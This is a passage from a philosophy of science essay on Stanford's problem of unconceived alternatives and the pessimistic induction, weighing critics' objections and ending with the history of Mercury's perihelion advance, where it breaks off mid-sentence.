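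The second change is a better example. By the 1840s the wave theory explained reflection, refraction, interference, diffraction and polarisation. Nobody had yet conceived of the quantum theory of light, which explains all the same effects, including Fresnel's bright spot, without an ether. Whether the evidence at the time supported it *about as well* as the wave theory is disputable, as it is for general relativity in Newton's day, because nothing known in 1840 gave anyone a reason to expect that light comes in packets.

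The caloric theory of heat is harder to classify. Physicists gave it up in the mid-nineteenth century for the view that heat is the motion of molecules. Laudan mentions kinetic theories of heat from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and his list includes a theory of heat as vibration, so the general idea was available the whole time caloric was accepted. A strict judge would therefore remove the entry, while a lenient one would keep it because nobody in 1790 had conceived of the statistical theory of molecular motion that eventually succeeded. The more detail a judge includes in describing the successor, the more likely it is to count as unconceived, and almost any new theory could be classified either way by changing the level of detail.

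Some replacements clearly fail the test. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move was, in Laudan's words, "strikingly unsuccessful" for some thirty years. Geologists had known about it and rejected it for decades before they adopted a heavily modified version in the 1960s.

### Sampling theories at random

Laudan and Stanford chose their cases to illustrate their arguments. Such cases prove that theories get replaced, but not how often, just as a list of plane crashes does not show how dangerous it is to fly.

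Even a complete list of replaced theories would not show how widespread replacement is. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, imagines 100 scientific fields, each with one accepted theory at a time and three changes of theory in its past. That makes 300 refuted theories and 100 current ones, so 75 per cent of successful theories have been refuted. But the total would be the same if ten fields had each changed theory thirty times and the other ninety had never changed at all. The philosopher Marc Lange called the neglect of this possibility the turnover fallacy. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, retells Lange's example of a ten-member company board that has seen 240 changes in ten years. A new member may expect to leave soon, but all the changes could have been in one seat, which changed hands twice a month while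 the other nine never did.

Saatsi defends Laudan on this point. Laudan wanted to break the link between success and truth, which requires only a pool of successful theories that are mostly false, however they are spread across the fields. Stanford cannot use this defence so easily, because he claims that missed rivals are typical of science.

In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi set out to use random cases instead of hand-picked ones. He searched three Oxford reference works, a dictionary of chemistry, a dictionary of physics and a companion to the history of modern science, for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He then used a random number generator to pick 40 of the 1,046 entries he found. He classed 32 (80 per cent) as accepted by scientists today, 5 (12.5 per cent) as still debated and 3 (7.5 per cent) as abandoned. The three abandoned entries were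 the ether, absolute space and epigenesis. His earlier study, with samples of 40 theories and 40 laws, had also found that many more survived than were abandoned.

The choice of books probably matters most. People consult a dictionary of physics to learn current physics, so its editors have little reason to cover discarded theories as fully as current ones. Mizrahi replies that these dictionaries include entries on discarded ideas, such as caloric and phlogiston. Those entries show that a random sample could include discarded ideas, but not that the dictionaries cover them in proportion to their number in history.

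Another problem is that some entries, such as "oxidation", "electron density" and "polar lipid", are not theories that anyone accepted by ruling out rivals. Six of the 32 accepted entries concern ions, and these would mostly be kept or abandoned together. "Atom" counts as one survivor, although physicists have replaced their theory of what an atom is several times since Dalton. Mizrahi answers a related objection by arguing that a word can keep referring to the same thing while beliefs about that thing change. This may support a realist's claim that Dalton was talking about real atoms, but it does not answer Stanford, because a fundamentally different theory of the atom is the kind of replacement his argument is about.

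Several of Mizrahi's verdicts are doubtful too. Mizrahi lists epigenesis, the view that an embryo's parts form gradually, as abandoned, whereas Laudan treats early developmental theories of the embryo as unsuccessful versions of a correct idea. Mizrahi puts "jumping genes" among the debated items, though biologists have accepted for decades that some pieces of DNA move around the genome. Mizrahi also classifies the multiverse as debated in this sample but as current in another.

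Counting epigenesis and jumping genes as accepted would raise the accepted share to 85 per cent. If all five debated items were eventually abandoned, the abandoned share would rise to 20 per cent. Sampling error alone leaves a similar range, since finding 3 abandoned items in a sample of 40 is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 2 to 20 per cent. Even an abandoned share of 20 per cent is far from a majority, so the sample counts against the claim that *most* of the things scientists posit end up abandoned. But Fahrbach, a realist, gives 20 per cent as an example of a fraction large enough to be a problem for realism. Counting theories instead of words could also change the figures far more than any of these adjustments.

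Mizrahi's other samples are weaker evidence. He searched Springer journals for articles containing "posit", "posited" or "positing", and took 50 random results from the life sciences and 50 from physics. He found 32 posits that scientists currently accept or use in the life sciences sample and 42 in the physics sample, and compared these with the twelve posits on Laudan's list. But the articles date from 1982 or later, when few scientists had reason to write about abandoned posits such as phlogiston, and Laudan's list has twelve entries only because he stopped there.

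### The growth of science

Fahrbach's objection to the lists is that their entries are old. He measures the amount of scientific work by the number of journal articles, which has doubled every 15 to 22 years for the past three centuries. If the number published each year doubles every *d* years, the share of all articles that appeared in the last *T* years is

1 − 1 ÷ 2^(*T*/*d*).

If the total number of publications doubles every 20 years, it doubled twice between 1970 and 2010, so 1 − ¼, or 75 per cent, of everything published up to 2010 appeared in those 40 years. Direct estimates agree with the formula. Scientists had published about 3 million articles before 1916 and between 60 and 80 million by 2010. Fahrbach concludes that at least 95 per cent of all scientific work has taken place since 1915, and at least 80 per cent since 1950.

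Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, within the first 5 per cent of all scientific work to date. The changes in theories of light were over by the 1930s. Fahrbach draws a timeline on which equal lengths represent equal amounts of scientific work. On it, the changes cluster at the far left and are followed by a long stretch without any, whereas on an ordinary timeline they look regular and likely to continue. He thinks his scale is the right one because more work generally means more varied and more demanding tests.

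He then looks at the best theories of the last 50 to 80 years and finds that practically none have been abandoned. His examples of stable theories include evolution, the conservation of mass-energy, the existence of 92 natural chemical elements, the brain as a network of neurons, and bacteria and viruses as the causes of infectious disease. He admits that many lesser results have not held up. Of 49 highly cited clinical studies that reported an effective treatment, later research contradicted 16 per cent and found weaker effects for another 16 per cent. He excludes these because a single study is not one of science's most successful theories.

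This exclusion is reasonable for clinical trials, but the category has no clear boundary. Fahrbach says he has no worked-out measure of success and relies on an intuitive one. Once a theory is rejected, it may seem never to have been among the best. Most geologists in 1950 believed that the continents stayed in place, and they gave up this belief within the period he examines. Some of the stable items, such as the claim that sound consists of waves in the air, are also very different from the fundamental theories that worry Stanford.

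Another reply is that recent theories have had little time to be replaced. By Mizrahi's dates, the phlogiston theory lasted from about 1703 to 1780 (77 years) and the caloric theory from about 1783 to 1850 (67 years). Fahrbach's window of 50 to 80 years is about as long, so a theory accepted in 1950 could remain stable throughout it and still last no longer than those two did. Fahrbach answers that years are the wrong unit, since scientists now do more testing in a decade than their predecessors did in a century.

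A further objection to that answer is that growth at a constant rate looks the same from every date. With a 20-year doubling time, a realist in 1900 could have calculated that scientists had done 82 per cent of their work since 1850, and could have pointed to Newton's mechanics and the ether as theories that had survived it. In a later paper, *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach replies that the realist of 1900 would have been arguing from much lower levels of success. He holds that today's best theories have passed far more and far better tests than any refuted theory, and that most refuted theories were only moderately successful.

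This difference between the two dates is real, and it is the strongest part of his case. A rival to the atomic theory now has to fit far more evidence than a rival to caloric did. But it is hard to know how much success is enough. Maxwell would have called the ether more than moderately successful, and Newton's mechanics had passed two centuries of precise tests. A theory can also build up a long record of passed tests without a thorough search for alternatives, and Fahrbach's figures measure the tests more directly than the search.

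### Base rates

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that success could still be a good sign of truth even if historians solved all these problems and confirmed Laudan's guess that six out of seven successful past theories were false. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain why with a medical test. One person in 1,000 has a disease. The test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. If 1,000 people take the test, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Most positive results are wrong even though the test is a good one, because the disease is rare.

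True theories may have been rare in the same way. In the invented figures below, 90 per cent of true theories and 5 per cent of false ones are successful in both periods, so success is an equally good test of truth in each.

| | Past | Present |
|---|---|---|
| True theories | 10 | 500 |
| True and successful | 9 | 450 |
| False theories | 1,080 | 500 |
| False and successful | 54 | 25 |
| Share of successful theories that are false | 54 of 63 (86%) | 25 of 475 (5%) |

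Laudan's ratio of six to one appears in the first column, yet a realist who trusted a successful theory today would be right 95 per cent of the time. The realist's accuracy depends on the base rate, the proportion of true theories in the whole population, which a list of successful theories that turned out to be false does not show.

This gives realists little support, because nobody knows that half of today's theories are true. Their main positive argument, the no-miracles argument, is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Magnus and Callender think it fails for the same reason. If realists know that a good share of current theories are true, they do not need the argument, and if they do not know this, the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, disagrees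 because the objection treats theories as if they were drawn at random from a population.

Saatsi raises a more basic problem, that nobody can say which theories belong in the table. The false and unsuccessful theories might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or every theory ever published in a journal. Adding 10,000 forgotten failures to the first column would cut the share of false theories that succeed from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, without changing anything about the successful theories.

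### What a count of missed rivals would need

Stanford's argument partly escapes this objection, because he does not reason from the falsity of past theories. But it has its own base rate, which is how often scientists missed a serious rival when they settled on a fundamental theory by elimination. Lewis held that a proper test of the pessimistic induction would need a survey of past theories, both true and false, successful and unsuccessful. To test Stanford's new induction, we would need to survey cases in which scientists accepted a theory, and choose those cases without knowing how each turned out.

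For each occasion, historians would have to establish that the scientific community accepted the theory, which is doubtful for pangenesis, and that it did so by ruling out rivals. They would have to decide how closely an earlier idea must resemble the later theory to count as the same, and then search the writings of the time for it. They would also have to judge how well the evidence then available supported the later theory. Continental drift would count as a replacement in which no rival had been missed, while the quantum theory of light would probably count as one in which a rival had been.

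Theories that have not been replaced are the hardest to score. If no rival has appeared, there may be none, or nobody may have thought of it yet. Historians could record only how long and how hard scientists have looked, so the survey would give a minimum for the number of missed rivals. In 1850, historians would have found none for Newton's mechanics, more than 160 years after he published it.

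## Arguments over whether the record applies to science today

Even a complete survey of the theories that past scientists failed to consider would describe only those scientists. Stanford's new induction extends the pattern to scientists today, and most of his critics dispute that step. Some argue that Darwin's failure to think of an alternative was not a failure of science as a whole, or that scientists have since become better at finding alternatives. Others accept the step but deny that it undermines realism.

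### Single scientists and whole communities

Stanford's detailed cases concern three individuals. In 2008 the philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith both objected that a community of scientists may think of alternatives that no single member would. In a passage that Stanford quotes, Godfrey-Smith argues that eliminative inference depends unusually heavily on the community and requires a reasonable number of people with the right incentives. He thinks today's communities differ in important ways from those of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, both in their size and in how information flows within them.

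The heredity cases give this objection some support. Ruhmkorff notes that other scientists soon proposed the alternatives that Stanford says were overlooked. Galton worked out a common-cause theory within seven years of Darwin's book, and de Vries suggested that every nucleus keeps the full set of hereditary particles three years before Weismann published *The Germ-Plasm*.

A large scientific community may think of a rival theory that any one member would probably miss. Suppose, for illustration, that each scientist in a field has an independent 1 per cent chance of thinking of a particular rival. With ten scientists, the chance that at least one will think of it is about 10 per cent. With 1,000, it is above 99.99 per cent. But scientists who learned from the same textbooks tend to miss the same things. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a shared assumption prevents all of them from thinking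 of the rival, the community's chance of finding it cannot exceed 50 per cent, however large the community is.

Stanford replies differently, arguing that even a community that keeps finding alternatives may never exhaust them, because the range of possible theories about fundamental matters seems to have no clear boundary. Ruhmkorff answers that this is a claim about how many rivals exist, whereas the historical record concerns how well people notice them. People may be bad at noticing rivals, but it does not follow that there are probably always rivals left to notice.

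Scientists in two imaginary fields have each replaced their main theory three times, always with one that nobody had conceived of when they accepted the old one. In the first field only four serious theories are possible, so the present one is the last and is true. In the second, the number of possible theories is unlimited, yet the historical record is the same. Ruhmkorff uses "Scarcity" for the view that each fundamental field has relatively few plausible alternatives, and "Plenitude" for the view that some will probably always remain. He argues that Stanford's evidence does not favour either view. If Scarcity is true, the past failures are even encouraging, because each one ruled out one of the few possible theories.

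Ruhmkorff also objects to Stanford's sample. Darwin, Galton and Weismann gave successive answers to the same question, so at most one of them could have been right, and their three failures provide little more evidence than one would. Stanford also can't include current theories, because nobody can say whether they have unconceived rivals, so his method could only find failures.

Stanford could make the weaker claim that the unreliability of individual scientists is reason enough for doubt, since none of them can tell when the search for alternatives is complete. Ruhmkorff compares this with distrusting an investment manager who has run 999 successful portfolios and one failure, because yours might be the next failure. Whether to trust the manager depends on the success rate, and in science nobody knows that rate. Stanford has also said that he will not base doubt on the mere possibility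 of a rival. But Ruhmkorff concedes that anyone who moves from eliminating rivals to full belief seems to need some reason to think that no serious rival is missing, and that realists have not supplied one. The objection therefore weakens Stanford's claim that such rivals probably exist, but it does not show that they probably don't.

### Evidence that builds up slowly

If scientists kept searching, replacements would eventually stop in the first imaginary field but continue in the second. Ruhmkorff (2019), in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, argues that evidence against unconceived rivals may accumulate in this way over generations, even if scientists have no such evidence now.

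He first works out what such evidence would have to do. Suppose scientists give their best theory a probability of 0.3, the other stated theories a combined 0.4, and the catch-all hypothesis 0.3. If they then refute all the other stated theories, Bayes' rule divides the freed 0.4 between the best theory and the catch-all in proportion to their original probabilities, so the best theory rises to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.3), or one half. If Stanford is right that there is probably an unstated theory at least as plausible as the best stated one, the catch-all should start at least as high as the best theory. Refuting the other stated theories can then never raise the best theory above about one half, and scientists would need evidence against the catch-all to raise it further.

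That evidence could take several forms. A theory might remain stable for a very long time despite scientists' vigorous efforts to replace it. Theories from different fields might fit together. There might also be reasons to think that scientists would have found a rival if one existed, for example because funders had supported work on unpopular ideas. Ruhmkorff does not expect such evidence within the lifetime of anyone now alive. He borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's comparison of scientists to masons adding to a cathedral, because the masons who begin a cathedral do not live to see it finished.

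Ruhmkorff calls the question of what scientists should believe in the meantime the cathedral problem. One answer is that they should believe only what present evidence supports, which leads to Stanford's instrumentalism. Ruhmkorff tentatively prefers a more permissive answer, which allows reasonable people to be more optimistic or more pessimistic about their best theories. One of his reasons is that nobody could follow Stanford's advice. To know which theories to treat as mere tools, an instrumentalist has to know which lists of alternatives are incomplete. But the scientists in Stanford's histories thought their own lists were complete, so scientists can't rely on whether a list seems complete.

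Even a list that covers every logical possibility can mislead. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* gives the example of human origins. For years researchers argued over whether modern humans evolved in Africa and spread out, or evolved separately in several regions. Together with a mix of the two and the denial that humans evolved at all, these options cover every possibility. But they were too coarse to test fairly, and as genetic data came in, researchers began comparing many detailed theories about how much different ancient populations had interbred.

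This difficulty affects realists as much as Stanford, since they too need to know which eliminations to trust. Realists also usually want more than permission to be optimistic. That permission allows someone to believe that the standard theory of gravity is approximately true, but gives no reason to think that doubters are mistaken.

### Whether scientists have become better at finding rivals

Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, calls Stanford's argument the most powerful challenge to realism but thinks realists can meet it. He argues that scientists now have much better methods for finding out about unobservable things, so their predecessors' failures are a poor guide to science today.

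Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, describes the realist view that theories closer to the truth make more reliable methods possible, and that these methods lead to still better theories. For instance, once physicists understood X-rays well enough, chemists could use them to work out how atoms are arranged in a crystal. Devitt, in *Realism/Anti-Realism*, reports Richard Boyd's realist argument that scientific methods produce successful predictions because scientists base them on approximately true theories.

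But a method that is good at testing theories may not be good at producing them. The philosopher Peter Lipton compared the growth of science to natural selection, with weak theories dying out and strong ones surviving. Magnus replies that scientists can only select theories that somebody has imagined, just as natural selection can only work on mutations that have occurred. Better instruments help somewhat, because an unexpected result can prompt a new theory, but nobody has shown that they help enough for scientists to think of every serious possibility.

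Stanford goes further, arguing that scientists have become worse at finding fundamentally new theories. He grants that scientific communities are larger, richer and better connected than in the past, and almost certainly better at testing and applying theories. But he thinks three large changes in how science is organised have discouraged radical ideas.

The first was the rise of science as a paid profession in the mid-nineteenth century. Before then, most people who did research had private money, a patron or another occupation. Darwin had family wealth, and Mendel was a friar. Such researchers could keep their living even if colleagues thought their ideas absurd. Professional scientists depended on their colleagues' good opinion and often set themselves apart from amateurs by restricting which questions and answers counted as scientific.

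After the Second World War, governments began to fund research through competitive proposals. Vannevar Bush made the case for what became the National Science Foundation, a major American funder of basic research. He wanted scientists to follow their own curiosity, but in practice they must first persuade a panel of peers that a project deserves the money. The physicist Luis Alvarez said that no group of peers would have approved his large bubble chamber, a device for detecting particles. Stanford's third change is the growth of "Big Science", in which a senior scientist directs a large group and junior members work on that scientist's programme. A leader who pursues a strange idea risks the careers of everyone in the group.

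Stanford supports this history with figures from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that funds medical research. The median age at which a researcher with a PhD first led an NIH-funded project rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Investigators under 40 received more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 and fewer than 17 per cent in 2003. These changes matter if young scientists are the most likely to question accepted theories, as the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued.

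Experiments have also tested reviewers for bias. Mahoney found in 1977 that referees rated a manuscript's methods more highly when its conclusions agreed with their presumed views. In 2000, Resch and colleagues sent reviewers invented studies of medical treatments. The reviewers preferred studies supporting conventional treatments to those supporting unorthodox ones, even when the evidence was equally strong.

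How agencies combine reviews may add to the problem. According to *Choose Your Moments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, agencies typically use a simple average of reviewers' scores, and novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Suppose three reviewers give a strange proposal 9, 9 and 3 out of 10, and a safe one 8, 8 and 8. The strange proposal averages 7 and loses, although two of the three reviewers preferred it.

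This evidence is better support for the claim that reviewers disfavour unusual work than for the claim that scientists fail to conceive of alternatives. A theorist can think of a rival without a grant. An idea that nobody funds is neglected, as Mendel's paper was, but it is not unconceived. Neglect and failure to conceive are connected, since a vague thought may take years of work to become a serious theory, and a scientist who expects no support may never start. But most of Stanford's figures come from American biomedicine, where experiments are expensive, and they are weak evidence about fundamental physics, where much of the work needs only time.

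No one has measured how often scientists proposed serious rival theories in 1800 or how often they do now. If the average scientist today were a tenth as likely to propose one, a community a hundred times larger would still produce ten times as many. Stanford admits that his three changes are hard to weigh against others, such as the greater diversity of scientists today. His conclusion that present communities are *more* vulnerable than past ones therefore goes beyond the evidence.

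Stanford is more convincing on the narrower point that size and good communication don't guarantee that a scientific community will avoid mistakes. He cites models by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which a community that shares more information agrees sooner but is more likely to settle early on a mistaken view. Godfrey-Smith had counted the flow of information as an advantage of modern science.

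Stanford suggests funding research in more varied ways, such as offering prizes or supporting talented people rather than specific projects. He thinks realists have less reason to want this, because they do not expect a search for radically different theories to succeed. Dellsén disagrees in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, using dark matter as an example. Cosmologists who accept general relativity infer that about 27 per cent of the universe's mass-energy is invisible matter. A few physicists are trying to explain the same observations by changing the theory of gravity instead. A realist about dark matter will expect them to fail. But a realist will be more confident than an anti-realist that a successful new theory is approximately true, and will also see a failure as stronger support for the current theory.

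Dellsén's argument fits well with Ruhmkorff's. Failure to find rivals to a theory can be evidence that none exist only if people have looked for them. If funders discourage radical work, a theory may remain accepted for a century without giving us much reason to think that it has no serious rival. Realists therefore have at least as much to lose from conservatism in science as Stanford does.

### Believing only the parts that survive

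Chakravartty accepts that today's scientists have probably missed serious alternatives but denies that this is a problem for realism, because realists already knew that later theories would replace present ones. They need a way to identify the parts of a theory that will survive replacement. If they have one, a missed alternative doesn't undermine realism about those parts, because it will agree with the present theory about them.

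Chakravartty's test is causal knowledge. When scientists know enough about something to manipulate it in detailed and systematic ways, they have the best possible reason to believe in it. He adds that they should believe in the properties they can manipulate more firmly than in any general theory of the things that have them. For example, J. J. Thomson, Robert Millikan, Ernest Rutherford and Niels Bohr held very different theories of the electron, but all of them believed in negative charge, and experimenters could use it to control things. Similarly, Fresnel thought light was a vibration in an ether. Physicists eventually gave up the ether but kept his equations for how much light a surface reflects and lets through.

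Stanford objects that views of this kind would save little of realism, because realists would have to stop believing much of current theories' account of the world. He also objects that realists can identify the surviving parts of a theory only afterwards. Scientists today credit the success of Fresnel's theory to its equations rather than to the ether, but they base this judgment on present theories, which Fresnel did not have. Realists therefore need a rule they can use now to decide which parts of current theories to trust.

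Chakravartty's test is meant to be such a rule. It correctly excludes the ether, since nobody could manipulate the ether separately from light. It also excludes the nineteenth-century theories of heredity, since Galton could move blood between rabbits but nobody could manipulate a gemmule. Chakravartty says no sophisticated realist would have been especially committed to those theories.

Heat is a harder case for Chakravartty's test. Eighteenth-century experimenters could mix hot and cold water and predict the final temperature by assuming that the total quantity of heat stays the same. They were manipulating heat systematically, and students still do the calculation. But the general principle behind it, that heat is never created or destroyed, is false, because friction produces heat and engines turn some of it into work. Scientists using the test would have been right to believe in the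 relations between the temperatures, but it is less clear that the test would have kept them from believing the principle. The test is useful, but applying it requires judging how much of a theory a successful manipulation supports, and scientists may judge this badly when they haven't thought of an alternative.

Chakravartty also argues that realists already needed an account of what survives theory change to answer the pessimistic induction, and that the same account would answer Stanford. He therefore calls Stanford's problem a novel red herring, meaning that the argument is new but requires no new reply.

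Magnus disagrees, because realists have other replies to the pessimistic induction that do not work against Stanford. Some realists say that past theories are impossible to count or sample properly. But scientists are easier to count, since a definite number of people lived between 1800 and 1850. Others point out that many discoveries have lasted, but to answer Stanford they would have to show that nobody in those fields later thought of a serious new possibility. And as Stanford himself argues, the superiority of today's theories does not show that today's theorists are more imaginative.

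Magnus also thinks that Stanford's problem explains why the successful theories cited in an older argument, the pessimistic induction, turned out false. If scientists rarely think of all the serious possibilities, we should expect them to often accept false theories and replace them later. Magnus uses Kuhn's account of science to explain why scientists miss possibilities. On that account, researchers make progress by sharing a framework and extending it in detail, without stopping to question everything at once. Such a community could not wait to survey every alternative and would be less productive if it tried.

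This seems a good reply to the charge that the argument is a red herring, but it does not refute Chakravartty's main proposal. Both arguments are much weaker if realists can say in advance what will survive. Otherwise, Magnus has given a better explanation of why realists should worry.

### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often argue that a theory is probably true because it explains the evidence better than any other. Van Fraassen objected that the best available theory may only be the best of a bad lot. He wrote in 1989 that there are probably many theories, some never formulated, that explain the evidence at least as well. Stanford tries to support that general worry with evidence from the history of science.

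Lipton answered that this doubt is unstable. The sceptic grants that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have, and denies only that the true one is likely to be among them. But scientists rank theories using background beliefs about which instruments work, which causes are common and which explanations are plausible. According to Magnus, Lipton argues that the ranking can be reliable only if those beliefs are approximately true. A sceptic who accepts the ranking must therefore accept that scientists have found a good deal of truth. The sceptic could instead deny that scientists can rank theories, but this would be the much older doubt, associated with David Hume, about whether any evidence supports a conclusion that goes beyond it.

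Foucault's experiment on the speed of light tests both arguments. Physicists were considering two main theories of light, particles and waves. They correctly ranked the wave theory higher because light travelled more slowly in water. The comparison relied on background beliefs about mirrors, lenses and the paths of light, and those beliefs were largely true, as Lipton's argument requires. Yet the wave theory was still wrong in fundamental ways, and physicists had not yet conceived of the quantum theory that replaced it. The background beliefs that allowed them to compare the two theories could not establish that these were the only possibilities.

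Darwin judged pangenesis to be better than Galton's theory partly because he falsely believed that guinea pigs pass on the effects of nerve injuries. His mistake supports Lipton's claim that reliable ranking of theories depends on true background beliefs. It also shows that scientists cannot take their reliability at ranking for granted.

Lipton's reply therefore works against someone who doubts all scientific theories at once while trusting scientists to rank them, but it does not show that any particular list of theories contains the true one. Magnus similarly distinguishes wholesale arguments, about science in general, from retail arguments, about specific claims. He rejects the wholesale version of Stanford's argument but accepts the retail version, which applies only where scientists relied on elimination without good reason to think their list was complete.

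The retail version covers less than Stanford hopes. For example, Stanford doubts that gravity bends the light of distant stars. Magnus replies that observers have seen the Sun do this during eclipses, and that extending the result from one typical star to others is a projective inference, a kind Stanford accepts. Magnus also suspects that the common ancestry of spiders and humans does not depend on elimination, because it is a claim about prehistoric creatures, which Stanford is willing to believe in. He thinks better targets are gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, and dark energy, which is supposed to drive the accelerating expansion of the universe. On this view, philosophers would have to examine each theory separately to decide whether to believe it.

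### What makes a rival serious

The retail argument still requires a way to tell serious rivals from idle ones. Stanford counts a rival as serious if scientists later accepted it. Magnus objects that seriousness depends on what people know at the time. In 1785 nobody had observed anything moving fast enough to reveal the effects of special relativity, so a physicist who heard of the theory could reasonably have dismissed it as a fantasy. Magnus compares this to the idea that we live in a computer simulation. If people woke up outside the simulation, they would accept that they had been living in one, but this does not oblige anyone to take the idea seriously today.

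Malavolta e Silva argues more generally that Stanford's argument needs a notion of a *relevant* alternative, and that no simple definition makes the argument as strong as it looks. Relevance could mean that a rival is objectively probable, or that past or present scientists would judge it probable. Objective probability is hard to establish for a theory that was itself later replaced. Past scientists would have thought many later theories absurd, so those theories would not count as relevant by their judgement. Present scientists would be using evidence and standards that their predecessors lacked, and Stanford's third condition was supposed to exclude later evidence.

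This complaint affects some cases more than others. Darwin's contemporaries could have taken the common-cause theory seriously, and Wallace preferred Galton's version of it after reading it. That theory counts as an unconceived alternative under any reasonable definition, whereas relativity in the eighteenth century counts only under some.

In *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) draw a related distinction between rivals that scientists happened not to conceive of and rivals that they could not have conceived of at the time. They argue that if some rivals were inconceivable, Stanford's conclusion applies only to certain phases in the replacement of theories, which leaves room for a modest realism. General relativity may have been inconceivable in Newton's day, since it uses a geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians developed in the nineteenth century. Whether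 a rival was conceivable matters more for judging how well Newton reasoned than for deciding whether his theory was true, since a rival that nobody could have conceived of may still be correct.

### Unconceived observations, models and experiments

Rowbottom, in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, drops the induction from past to present and puts the burden of proof on realists. Scientists can judge how well a theory compares with its known rivals. To say that it is probably true, they also need some idea of how it would compare with the unknown ones, and Rowbottom asks what entitles realists to assume that it would still be better. He then argues that scientists also fail to conceive of things other than theories.

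In one of his examples, which is imaginary, archaeologists in 1850 find that an ancient people covered their temples with pictures of what look like ducks, and conclude that they held ducks sacred. Nobody has heard of rabbits, because a virus wiped them out long ago. Then someone discovers the preserved remains of a rabbit, and a young archaeologist sees that the pictures could equally well show rabbits, because the long bills could be long ears. The archaeologists now have a different idea of what they observed, though the pictures are the same, and a theory that seemed well supported has an equal rival.

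His other examples are historical. Newton's theory of gravity explained so much about the tides that British scientists in the eighteenth century saw little reason to study them further. But tides on a coast depend on details of the sea that nobody had thought of then, including a type of wave that Lord Kelvin described much later. The scientists overestimated how much they could explain because they did not know what they had left out. It can also take a long time to work out what a theory predicts. Physicists were still finding new ways to apply Newton's mechanics more than a century after his death.

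Scientists can also fail to think of experiments, and a test no one has thought of cannot provide evidence for or against a theory. Researchers could have run blind trials, in which participants do not know which treatment they are getting, centuries before anyone did. The first on record took place in the late eighteenth century, when commissioners appointed by Louis XVI investigated the supposed healing power of "animal magnetism".

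Rowbottom's argument goes further than van Fraassen's. If scientists have missed important observations, predictions or tests, they may be wrong even about which of their existing theories is best. But this wider doubt is also more vulnerable to Lipton's reply, because anyone who distrusts scientists' rankings has to explain why that distrust does not undermine nearly all reasoning from evidence. Rowbottom says he is only posing a challenge, whereas Stanford asks for evidence that a rival exists. By that standard, the examples of the tides and the blind trials show that such omissions happen, but not how often they lead scientists to the wrong theory. The trials also show that scientists can repair an omission, and once researchers had the method, they could use it to test many other treatments.

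## What Bayesian updating does when the true theory is not on the list

If scientists express their confidence as probabilities, we can calculate how much a missing theory distorts those probabilities. Mercury's orbit is a good example, because astronomers spent more than fifty years comparing explanations for an oddity in it before anyone thought of the right one.

### Mercury's unexplained motion

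Mercury goes round the Sun in an ellipse, and the ellipse itself slowly turns. Its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, therefore moves forward a little with each orbit. By Newton's theory, the pull of the other planets should move it about 530″ per century. (The sign ″ stands for a second of arc, which is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced that Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, advances faster than Newtonian theory predicted. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) describes how he used records of 13 transits of Mercury across the Sun between 1661 and 1848. The November transits nearly matched his calculations, but the May ones needed much larger corrections, which grew over time. Adding 38.3 arcseconds (″) per century to the perihelion's predicted advance removed the discrepancy.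 The American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 42.95″ in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, and later gave 41.24″.

Le Verrier had met a similar problem with Uranus and solved it in 1846 by calculating where an unseen planet must be. An observer in Berlin then found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) quotes his remark that year that the law of gravitation should be changed only after every other explanation had failed. For Mercury he again proposed unseen matter, either a planet closer to the Sun, later called Vulcan, or a group of asteroids.

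In *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* (1894), the American astronomer Asaph Hall reviewed the explanations proposed for the extra turning of Mercury's orbit. Observers had reported seeing planets inside Mercury's orbit in 1859 and 1878, but nobody had confirmed the sightings, and such planets would also disturb the other planets. A flattened Sun would turn Mercury's orbit, but measurements showed the Sun to be almost exactly round. A force law borrowed from the theory of electricity produced only a small part of the motion. Hall wrote that "at present, no explanation of this motion remains."

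In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the exponent is 2. Hall suggested changing it to 2.00000016, which he calculated would produce the whole unexplained advance of Mercury's orbit. Under such a law, an orbit turns forward on each circuit by a fraction of a full turn equal to half the exponent's excess over 2. Here that fraction is 0.00000008, and a full turn is 1,296,000″, so the orbit advances about 0.104″ per circuit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43″.

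Newcomb tested the candidates one by one in the 1890s. A flattened Sun would have to be out of round by more than half a second of arc, and careful measurements found no such bulge. A planet heavy enough to explain Mercury's motion could hardly have escaped notice. A ring of small bodies would have to be tilted at an unlikely angle to avoid shifting the planes of Mercury's and Venus's orbits in the wrong direction. The dust that reflects sunlight to produce the zodiacal light, a faint glow after dusk, had the same problem. Hall's exponent survived, and it also accounted for a smaller surplus in the orbit of Mars, so Newcomb provisionally accepted it. His eliminative inference had left him with a false theory. Astronomers eventually gave up Hall's law as well. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) explains that the exponent that fits Mercury gives wrong results for other planets.

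Albert Einstein presented the answer to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on 18 November 1915. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, translate the paper. In general relativity, the equation for a planet's orbit has one more term than Newton's, and that term turns the orbit on each circuit by

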